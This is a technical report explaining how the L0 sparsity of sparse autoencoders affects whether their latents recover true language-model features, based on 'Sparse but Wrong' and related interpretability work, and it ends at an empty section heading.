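# "Sparse but Wrong": how to choose the L0 sparsity of a sparse autoencoder

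## What L0 is and why it was treated as a free choice

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another one, usually a language model. It takes the list of numbers that the language model computes at one layer for a single token (a word or part of a word) and rebuilds that list from a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept that a person can recognise. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, traces SAEs to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and notes that by mid-2024 they worked on models with billions of parameters.

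The L0 of an SAE is the average number of its units that are active per token, and whoever trains the SAE has to choose it. Researchers long treated this as a free choice, assuming that a lower L0 loses detail but doesn't otherwise distort the result. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue instead that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained at a wrong one learns units that blend several concepts.

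### Activations as sums of features

Call the list of numbers for one token an activation, and write it as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a language model represents each concept as a direction in this $d$-dimensional space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present, each scaled by a strength $m_i$:

$$x = m_1 f_1 + m_2 f_2 + \dots + m_g f_g$$

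Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A concept the model represents this way is called a feature. Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that language models arrange some concepts in circles, which the hypothesis does not cover. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave such cases aside.

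The number of features $g$ can be far larger than $d$. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Because the angles are not exact, each active feature slightly distorts the reading of every other. Only a few features are active on any one token, so this interference stays small enough for the model to work. Packing features in this way is called superposition. For example, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test set of artificial activations, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 features per dimension.

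In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts, and looking at neurons one by one does not reveal the features. SAEs are meant to separate these features.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE has $h$ hidden units, usually many more than $d$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write its two steps as

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

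$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation, measures how strongly the result points along each hidden unit's encoder direction, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the values to zero. The second line, the decoder, computes the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ as the sum of the active units' decoder directions, weighted by the values in $a$, plus $b_{\text{dec}}$. This has the same form as the sum of features above. If all goes well, the decoder directions are the $f_i$ and the values in $a$ are the $m_i$.

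Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many units, which some designs omit. The third revives "dead" units, which have stopped firing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that up to 90% of units were dead in large SAEs trained without countermeasures. No term in the loss measures whether a unit matches a concept. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few units, and researchers hope that units matching concepts are the most efficient way to produce them.

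The hidden units of an SAE are called latents. Much of the older literature also calls them "features", and the abstract of *Sparse but Wrong* uses "SAE features" in this sense. Elsewhere in the paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish the two terms because their main claim is that latents can fail to match features.

### Counting active latents

L0 takes its name from the "L0 norm" of a vector, which is simply the number of its entries that are not zero. The L0 of an SAE is the average of that count over many inputs. Take an invented SAE with five latents and four tokens, and suppose that the encoder, with negative values already at zero, gives these numbers:

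| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0 |

Thirteen entries are above zero, so L0 is 13/4 = 3.25. Lowering L0 to 2 requires setting five of them to zero, and SAE designs differ mainly in how they do this.

A TopK SAE, the design of Gao and colleagues, keeps the $K$ largest values for each token. With $K = 2$ it keeps 3.1 and 2.4 for token A and drops the 1.8, while for token B it keeps 2.0 and 0.3. L0 is 2 by construction. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, thought it too rigid to give every token the same number of latents. Their version pools a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times K$ largest values in the pool. In the example it keeps the eight values from 1.1 upwards,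 so token A gets three latents, B one, and C and D two each. The average is still 2. On real activations, Bussmann and colleagues saw a single latent fire on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The average need not be a whole number either, which is useful for experiments. After training they replace the pooling with one fixed threshold, so that the result for a token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

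Other designs control L0 indirectly, through a penalty. The oldest adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the values in $a$ (the L1 norm) to the loss. For one latent whose correct strength is $m$ and whose decoder direction has length one and is orthogonal to the others, training minimises $(m - a)^2 + \lambda a$. The minimum is at $a = m - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $m$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore produces sparsity by setting weak activations to zero, but it also makes every remaining activation too small by $\lambda/2$, a bias known as shrinkage. The resulting L0 depends on how many strengths are above $\lambda/2$, which nobody knows before training.

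*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) removed the shrinkage with the JumpReLU SAE. Each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values below it become zero and values above it pass unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, so it no longer depends on how strongly they fire. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses an estimate of the gradient of the average loss, based on values close to the threshold. A threshold stops moving when its latent's weakest activations each reduce the error by just $\lambda$. In effect, $\lambda$ is how much a latent must reduce the error to be kept active, and L0 is the number of latents that do so. If every latent in the table had a threshold of 1.0, L0 would be 2; raising the threshold to 1.5 would lower L0 to 1.5.

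The sparsity coefficient that yields a given L0 differs from model to model, and trainers find it by trial and error. To get near 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on the language model GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Some later work instead penalises the distance from a chosen L0, though training can still miss the target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 256 ended at 122 and 203 once the experimenters added enough noise. These methods differ in convenience, but as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, everyone who trains an SAE must choose a target L0 somehow.

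### The sparsity–reconstruction plot

Lowering L0 normally raises the reconstruction error, because fewer latents have to do the same work. A bare error figure therefore says little about a design, which might owe a good score to a generous L0. The usual remedy is to train each design at several values of L0 and plot error against L0, with one curve per design. The lowest curve wins. (Many authors plot the share of variance explained, and then the highest curve wins.)

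Researchers used this plot to argue for all the designs described above. Gao and colleagues used it to show that TopK beat the older L1 design at 32,768 latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B and found that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK at a given L0. Bussmann and colleagues then found that BatchTopK beat both on GPT-2 Small. They also complained that earlier work had compared JumpReLU SAEs with others that had quite different L0s, because there was no way to fix L0. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) still presents such curves as a useful basis for comparing designs, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) measures a new design against the curve of an older one.

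Anyone who ranks SAEs this way assumes that, at equal L0, the SAE with lower error is better. That seems hard to dispute, since SAEs are trained to reconstruct their inputs. The plot also suggests that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other. Its curves slope smoothly with no clear stopping point, so the choice appears to depend on how much error a researcher will accept in return for fewer active latents. The underlying assumption is that as L0 falls, the decoder directions stay the same and only the weakest latents stop firing.

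Probably few researchers would have defended either assumption outright. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a better curve was not the real goal, since an SAE with infinitely many latents, one for every possible direction, could copy any activation perfectly with a single active latent and reveal nothing about its structure. They also had evidence that L0 affects more than detail. On 61 tasks that tested whether some latent detected a known concept, scores first rose and then fell as $K$ grew, while explanations of latents in terms of token patterns got worse with more active latents. These results count against the idea that all low values are equally good, but Gao and colleagues treated the choice as a complicated trade-off and proposed no correct value. Bussmann and colleagues, who judged BatchTopK by error and L0, acknowledged that they had not directly tested whether people could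 interpret its latents.

### Data with known features

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore start with synthetic data. They choose a set of feature directions, set how often and how strongly each feature fires, and add up the active ones to make artificial activations. They can then compare an SAE against the true feature directions and the true average number of active features.

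The true L0 is the average number of features active per input. The smallest dataset in "Sparse but Wrong" has five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so its true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34. A language model's true L0 is unknown, and the concept only makes sense to the extent that the model's activations are sums of separate features.

The other yardstick is the ground-truth SAE, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build by hand. It has one latent per feature, uses the true feature directions in both encoder and decoder, and sets the biases to zero. When the features have length one and stand at right angles, multiplying an activation by the direction $f_j$ cancels every term of the sum except one:

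$$f_j \cdot x = \sum_i m_i\,(f_j \cdot f_i) = m_j$$

In this correct SAE, each latent's activation equals the strength of its own feature, so the decoder reconstructs the input activation without error as long as the latents for all active features can be on. When L0 is set below the true L0, some of those latents must stay off. The correct SAE then has a higher reconstruction error than a trained SAE with wrong latents, so a plot of reconstruction error against L0 would lead a researcher to reject the correct one.

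Correlation between features makes that possible. Two features are correlated if they fire together more often than expected by chance, and anti-correlated if they do so less often. If two features each fire on 40% of inputs and are independent, both fire on 16% of inputs. With a correlation of 0.4 the share is 25.6%, and with −0.4 it is 6.4%. Correlation depends only on when features fire, so two features whose directions are at right angles can still be strongly correlated. Both correlation and anti-correlation are common in language. For example, "country" and "North America" often go together, whereas a token about French poetry is unlikely to also be about Harry Potter.

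### The thesis and its versions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that an SAE recovers the right features only when its L0 matches the true L0. If L0 is too low, training makes latents mix in positive parts of correlated features and negative parts of anti-correlated ones, because this lowers the error. If L0 is too high, training leads to other faulty solutions that also mix features. They also say that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

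The idea grew out of *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, May 2025), which showed that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features. An SAE whose L0 is too low has a similar shortage, because too few latents can fire at once even when there are enough in total. Separate 2025 papers by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Bussmann and colleagues had also reported that SAEs with a low L0 did worse on practical tasks, but there was no settled explanation.

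The argument about L0 was first published in posts on the forum LessWrong in 2025. One of them, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, demonstrated the effect on 20 synthetic features but offered no reliable way to find the correct L0. As a stopgap, it tried adding two losses, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released the first version of *Sparse but Wrong* on 22 August 2025, with a measure meant to guide the search for the correct L0. The final version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), replaces that measure with a simpler one, the average similarity between decoder directions.

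## Why a low L0 makes latents mix features

### Five features

The five-feature dataset in *Sparse but Wrong* has a true L0 of 2, and its features are orthogonal directions in a 20-dimensional space. Feature $f_0$ has a correlation of 0.4 with each of $f_1$ to $f_4$, which are uncorrelated with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one BatchTopK SAE on this data at an L0 of 2 and another at 1.8. They initialized the second from the ground-truth SAE, so any error in the result had to come from training moving it away from the correct solution rather than from a failure to find it.

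At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. At 1.8, the decoder directions of the latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each gained a positive component of $f_0$, but no component of each other's features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlation to −0.4, the same four latents gained a negative component of $f_0$. When they then varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation, grew with its size and vanished at zero.

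The mixing also grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents resembled the features too little for the mixing to be measured meaningfully. When the feature directions overlapped slightly, as they do in superposition, the pattern was noisier but still clear. That test used an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 damaged the SAE too badly once the directions overlapped.

Negative mixing is probably the bigger worry for language models. A latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature, which has no sensible interpretation.

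### Fifty features and the misleading plot

The larger dataset has 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with random correlations in when they fire. Their firing probabilities fall from 0.345 for the most common feature to 0.05 for the rarest, and the true L0 is 11. The stated probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the features presumably fire a little more often than stated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. When the L0 was 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the worst.

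To find out why training produces latents that mix features, "Sparse but Wrong" set the ground-truth SAE to an L0 of 5, the same as the trained SAE, and measured both on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE, so mixing features lowered the loss.

This undermines the sparsity–reconstruction plot as a way to judge SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted one curve for trained SAEs and another for the ground-truth SAE, whose directions they held fixed while changing only how many latents could fire. The trained SAEs had lower reconstruction error at every L0 below the true L0, even at an L0 of 1, where their latents were almost unrelated to the true features.

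The objection applies to comparisons below the true L0. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so researchers can't tell which part of such a plot to trust.

Larger synthetic tests also showed that an SAE can have low reconstruction error without having correct latents. *SynthSAEBench* compared several designs at L0s from 15 to 45. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of their latents to reconstruct the input on their own, recovered features better but explained less variance. When the features were more strongly correlated, the SAEs explained more variance but their latents detected features slightly less accurately, as one would expect if SAEs exploit correlations. However, these SAEs had only 4,096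 latents for 16,384 features, so the shortage of latents may account for much of the mixing.

A correct L0 doesn't guarantee correct features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance in synthetic data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The SAEs' settings matched the data and the features were independent, so neither a wrong L0 nor correlation can explain the poor recovery. The clean recovery at an L0 of 11 in the 50-feature experiment may be due partly to its small, simple dataset.

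### What goes wrong when L0 is too high

At an L0 of 18, the SAE trained on the 50 features also learned mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct. The cause is different from the one at a low L0. When more latents are available than an input needs, both the correct SAE and many incorrect ones reconstruct the input perfectly, so the reconstruction error cannot be used to tell them apart.

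*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains a proof for the simplest case, in which all the data lie along a single direction $v$. Take a direction $u$ at right angles to $v$ and two latents with decoder directions

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

If both latents fire with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is $av$. Two more latents, pointing the opposite way, handle negative $a$. This works for every angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many SAEs that reconstruct perfectly but have no latent along $v$. Two such SAEs can have decoder directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. An L0 of 1 would rule out these solutions because they require two latents to fire together.

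When L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct SAE, even if it starts there, because a wrong SAE has lower error. When L0 is too high, the correct SAE has the lowest possible error, but some wrong SAEs match it.

### The two-feature proof

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the low-L0 claim with two theorems. Theorem F.1 concerns two features at right angles and an SAE with two latents, where only the latent with the larger projection fires. The SAE has no biases and is tied, meaning that each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding.

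Their worked example has $f_1$ firing alone on 40% of inputs ($P_1 = 0.4$) and both features firing on another 40% ($P_{12} = 0.4$), always with strength 1. Feature $f_2$ never fires alone. The true L0 is therefore 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. They fix the second latent at $f_2$ and let the first be a mixture:

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the correct latent. The squared errors for the two kinds of input are

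$$\mathcal{L}_{f_1} = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{f_1+f_2} = \frac{(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

With the correct latent, the SAE reconstructs $f_1$ perfectly but misses all of $f_2$ when both fire, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the error is 0.308 when $f_1$ fires alone and 0.077 when both fire, so the expected loss is 0.154. This is close to the minimum over $\alpha$, which is 0.153 at $\alpha \approx 0.618$.

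But fixing the second latent at $f_2$ makes the example odd, because $f_2$ never occurs alone. The mixed latent therefore has the larger projection on every input, and the second latent never fires. Suppose instead that both latents can move, and take $l_1 = f_1$ and $l_2 = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. When only $f_1$ is present, the projections onto $l_1$ and $l_2$ are 1 and 0.71, so $l_1$ fires and reconstructs the input exactly. When both features are present, the projections are 1 and 1.41, so $l_2$ fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$ and again reconstructs the input exactly, so the loss is zero in both cases.

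The theorem's conclusion still holds, since the unmixed SAE is not optimal. But the best SAE learns one correct latent and one for the combination, rather than two blurred features. Its perfect reconstruction depends on $f_2$ never firing alone. If $f_1$ alone, $f_2$ alone and the pair are all equally common, no two latents can reconstruct all three cases perfectly. The best SAE then keeps one latent pure and mixes the other with $\alpha \approx 0.62$, which is the form the theorem assumes.

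### The general theorem and its sign problem

Theorem F.2 covers any number of features and a TopK SAE that keeps $K$ latents per input, again tied and without biases. It starts from the unmixed SAE and tilts latent $i$ slightly towards another feature $f_j$:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

The inputs that matter are those on which latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ misses the cut. Call this event $A$. The part of the input that involves the two features is $m_i f_i + m_j f_j$, and the tilted latent reconstructs it as

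$$\frac{m_i + \varepsilon m_j}{1 + \varepsilon^2}\,(f_i + \varepsilon f_j)$$

Subtracting this from the input and adding up the squared errors along $f_i$ and $f_j$ gives

$$E_A(\varepsilon) = \frac{(\varepsilon m_i - m_j)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}, \qquad \left.\frac{dE_A}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2 m_i m_j$$

On other inputs the tilt costs something, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. If both latents fire, the extra error is $\varepsilon^2(m_i^2 + m_j^2)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. If latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is absent, it is $\varepsilon^2 m_i^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. If latent $i$ doesn't fire, nothing changes. For a small enough tilt the squared terms are negligible, which leaves

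$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0$$

A small positive tilt therefore always lowers the loss, and the unmixed SAE is not even a local minimum.

The algebra is right, but the result doesn't match the experiments. Both strengths are positive whenever event $A$ occurs, so the derivative is negative for every pair of features that can produce the event, whether correlated, independent or anti-correlated. The theorem therefore predicts positive mixing in all three cases, but the five-feature SAEs showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. "Sparse but Wrong" tries to close this gap in Remark F.3, after the proof, by stating that correlation sets the sign of $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$ and that anti-correlated features therefore mix negatively. That can't be right, because the proof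 relies on $m_i m_j$ being positive.

The theorem also applies when $K$ equals the true L0, not just when $K$ is lower. Event $A$ is possible whenever some input has more than $K$ active features, and the true L0 is only an average, so some inputs can exceed it. With five independent features that each fire 40% of the time, 32% of inputs have more than two active. By the theorem, a TopK SAE with $K = 2$ would drift from the correct solution on this data, even though 2 is the true L0. BatchTopK largely avoids the problem because it can use more latents on inputs that need them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK SAEs separately, but expect their results to carry over.

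### How a decoder bias fixes the sign

The SAEs in the experiments had a decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out. The following derivation, which is original to this report, shows that the bias is enough to give the mixing the same sign as the correlation.

We treat BatchTopK as a single threshold shared by all latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do in an appendix. Whether latent $j$ fires then depends only on the strength of feature $j$. We also assume that an active feature's strength does not depend on which other features are active.

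Start from the unmixed SAE and let $b_j$ be the component of the bias along $f_j$. When latent $j$ fires, the reconstruction along $f_j$ is exact, since the encoder subtracts the bias and the decoder adds it back. When latent $j$ is off, the squared error along $f_j$ is $(m_j - b_j)^2$, where $m_j = 0$ if the feature is absent. The best bias is the average amount that the SAE would otherwise miss:

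$$b_j = \mathbb{E}[m_j \mid j \text{ off}]$$

Now tilt latent $i$ towards $f_j$ as before. The algebra is the same as in the theorem, with $u_i = m_i - b_i$ and $u_j = m_j - b_j$ in place of the strengths. The tilt also changes which activations make the cut, but BatchTopK keeps their total number fixed and all those at the threshold reduce the error equally, so these swaps cancel for a small tilt. The important difference is that inputs without feature $j$ now count too. On those inputs the bias adds some $f_j$ that should not be there, and $u_j$ is negative. The slope becomes

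$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(i \text{ on}, j \text{ off})\;\mathbb{E}[u_i u_j \mid i \text{ on}, j \text{ off}]$$

Here $u_i$ is always positive, because latent $i$ has fired. Let $p$ be the probability that feature $j$ is active, $p'$ the same probability when feature $i$ is active, $q$ the share of feature $j$'s activations that fall below the threshold, and $\mu$ their average strength. Substituting these gives

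$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(i \text{ on})\;\mathbb{E}[u_i \mid i \text{ on}]\;\frac{\mu\, q\,(p' - p)}{1 - p + pq}$$

Every factor except $p' - p$ is positive or zero. A positive tilt therefore lowers the loss if feature $j$ is more common than usual when feature $i$ is active, and a negative tilt lowers it if feature $j$ is less common. For independent features the slope is zero. In the five-feature data, $p = 0.4$ and $p'$ is 0.64 for a positive correlation or 0.16 for a negative one, so the two slopes are equal in size and opposite in direction. The slope gets steeper as L0 falls and $q$ rises, and it is zero when no activation falls below the threshold. These results all match what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed.

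*Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) gives separate evidence that trained biases behave this way. It trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned one feature cleanly, and the bias learned the other with a strength of 0.2, which is exactly that feature's mean activation, since it fired 20% of the time at strength 1.

The calculation gives only the direction in which training moves away from the unmixed solution once the bias has settled, not where training ends. It is also not conclusive for TopK, where latents compete within each input and one latent firing can prevent another from firing.

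The bias also affects the comparison of errors at an L0 of 5, because the trained SAE has a bias and the ground-truth SAE does not. Giving the ground-truth SAE its best bias would lower its error by the sum of $b_j^2$ times the probability that latent $j$ is off. With the published firing rates, this reduction is roughly 0.6 to 0.8, or about a third of the gap between 4.88 and 2.73. Most of the trained SAE's advantage must therefore come from its altered latents, so the difference in bias does not undermine the argument against the plot.

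### Feature hedging and feature absorption

Two other known failures also produce latents that combine features, and they call for different remedies.

Feature hedging happens when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. In Chanin and colleagues' single-latent experiments, the latent for $f_1$ included a positive component of $f_2$ when the features were positively correlated and a negative component when they were anti-correlated. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented positive mixing but not negative mixing, because a negative component does not make the latent fire more often. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features despite the correlation. Hedging corresponds to $q = 1$ in the formula above, where feature $j$ has no latent and the SAE misses all of its activations. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that mixing from a low L0 is a form of hedging.

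An SAE can have both too few latents and too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data. They reasoned that an SAE of this size should track the 25 most common features, which have a true L0 of 7.6. The latents mixed features least when L0 was near that value, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. An SAE that is too narrow therefore mixes features even at the correct L0, and the correct L0 depends on the SAE's width.

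Feature absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature fires only when another does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with S but doesn't fire on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction.

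Their proof makes the incentive explicit. Let $f_2$ fire only together with $f_1$, both with strength 1, and let $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measure the absorption. The general latent has encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$. The specific latent has encoder direction $f_2$ and decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are present, the latents fire with strengths $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

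$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the sum of the activations is $2 - \delta$. A penalty on that sum therefore favours full absorption.

| | Mixing from a low L0 | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arises when | Too few latents can fire at once | The SAE has fewer latents than features | One feature fires only with another |
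| Driven by | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Gets worse with | Lower L0 | Fewer latents | More latents, lower L0 |

At $\delta = 1$ the specific latent points along $f_1 + f_2$, which is also the zero-loss solution to the example in Theorem F.1. That example is also a hierarchy, since $f_2$ fires only when $f_1$ does, and its best solution is absorption. It is therefore a poor illustration of mixing between features that are merely correlated. The five-feature experiment is better evidence because each of its features can fire without the others.

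Widening an SAE reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Raising L0 reduces the pressure that causes both low-L0 mixing and absorption, but it may not remove absorption that is already there. The reconstruction is exact with or without absorption, so removing it would not lower the reconstruction error.

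## Choosing L0 from the similarity of decoder directions

When several latents mix in parts of the same feature, their decoder directions move closer together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to look for the right L0 in language models. For an SAE with $h$ latents and decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$, they define decoder pairwise cosine similarity as

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

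This is the average over all pairs of latents, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. The method is to train SAEs of the same width at a range of L0s, compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each, and choose the L0 where it is lowest. Some curves are nearly flat above the correct L0 and have no clear minimum, so one looks instead for the "elbow", the point just before $c_{\text{dec}}$ jumps as L0 falls. Computing $c_{\text{dec}}$ takes a few lines of code and needs no activations, so nearly all the compute goes into training the SAEs.

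Take three latents that each contain a share $\gamma = 0.3$ of a common feature $g$:

$$d_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\, f_i + \gamma\, g \approx 0.954 f_i + 0.3 g$$

If all the features are perpendicular, only the $g$ parts overlap. Each pair then has a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0.09, compared with 0 for unmixed latents. If the third latent contained −0.3 of $g$ instead, two of the three cosines would be −0.09 and a plain average would be −0.03. Because $c_{\text{dec}}$ averages absolute values, it would still be 0.09, so negative mixing counts as much as positive mixing. A fourth latent pointing along $g$ would have a cosine of 0.3 with each of the original three and raise $c_{\text{dec}}$ to 0.195.

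In superposition, even correct latents overlap a little. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.029 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. If every latent included a 0.3 share of $g$, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise to about 0.09, which is easy to see. With a 0.1 share, it would rise only to 0.030. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that systematic mixing typically outweighs the random overlaps, but this is true only if the mixing is strong and widespread.

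Dead latents count as much as live ones in $c_{\text{dec}}$, so if the share of dead latents changes with L0, the curve can move for reasons unrelated to mixing.

### The earlier metric

The first version of "Sparse but Wrong" used a different measure, the Nth decoder projection. To compute it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training activations onto all the decoder directions and took the Nth largest result. N is far larger than the number of active latents, so the latent at that rank should be unrelated to the input, and its projection should be close to zero. If many latents contain parts of common features, even unrelated latents overlap with the input, which increases the Nth projection.

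The user has to choose N, and a value near half the number of latents worked best. In language models, the sharp rise at low L0 appeared for every N tested, but the curve at high L0 sometimes had a clear minimum and sometimes was almost flat. A later revision put $c_{\text{dec}}$ in an appendix as an alternative, said that neither measure was inherently better, and advised people to try both. $c_{\text{dec}}$ has no N to set, and the final version uses it throughout.

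Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first said that they could determine the correct L0, but in the final version they say that $c_{\text{dec}}$ can help guide the search for it. The weaker claim fits the theory better.

### What Theorem G.1 leaves open

Theorem G.1 is the formal argument for $c_{\text{dec}}$. It compares two SAEs, each with $h$ latents, on data with $h+1$ perpendicular features, $f_1$ to $f_h$ and a frequent feature $g$. The first SAE has one latent along each $f_i$, so its $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. In the second, latent $i$ contains a share $\gamma_i$ of $g$, as in the example above, and the decoder directions of latents $i$ and $j$ have a cosine similarity of $\gamma_i \gamma_j$. If at least two of the shares are not zero, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is above zero.

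This proof does not involve L0. The theorem assumes that the SAE mixes features and shows that mixing raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. To conclude that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest at the true L0, one would also have to prove that trained SAEs mix features least there.

A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ does not guarantee correct latents, especially when L0 is too high. Two latents at an angle $\theta$ on either side of a feature $v$ can reconstruct it perfectly when both fire. At $\theta = 45°$ they are perpendicular, so if no other latent uses the extra direction $u$, they add nothing to $c_{\text{dec}}$, although neither points along $v$. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such solutions.

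The theorem also assumes that features are perpendicular, but related concepts may have similar directions. If this similarity is the same at every L0, it raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ equally everywhere and doesn't move the minimum. But the directions for "French text" and "Italian text", for example, might have a cosine of 0.2. Few tokens belong to both, so the features are anti-correlated, and a low L0 could make each latent include a negative component of the other feature. A latent along $f_1 - 0.2 f_2$ is exactly perpendicular to $f_2$, so mixing would lower $c_{\text{dec}}$, and choosing the SAE with the lowest value would select the wrong one.

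The two directions may be similar because both contain a "Romance language" feature. If a correct SAE gave this feature its own latent, the remaining parts could be perpendicular. Closely related pairs are also probably a small minority, so they may barely affect an average over all pairs. Still, a researcher who uses $c_{\text{dec}}$ is assuming something about how the model arranges its concepts.

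There is some ambiguous evidence on this. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on how similar the most similar pair of directions needs to be. For 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.5. They found that pretrained SAEs often had pairs above it, and took this as a sign that the decoders are unreliable. But the limit only shows that a better-separated set of directions exists, not that the language model uses one. Lee and colleagues also objected to decoder similarity as a measure of quality because it ignores how latents respond to data.

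### Tests on synthetic data

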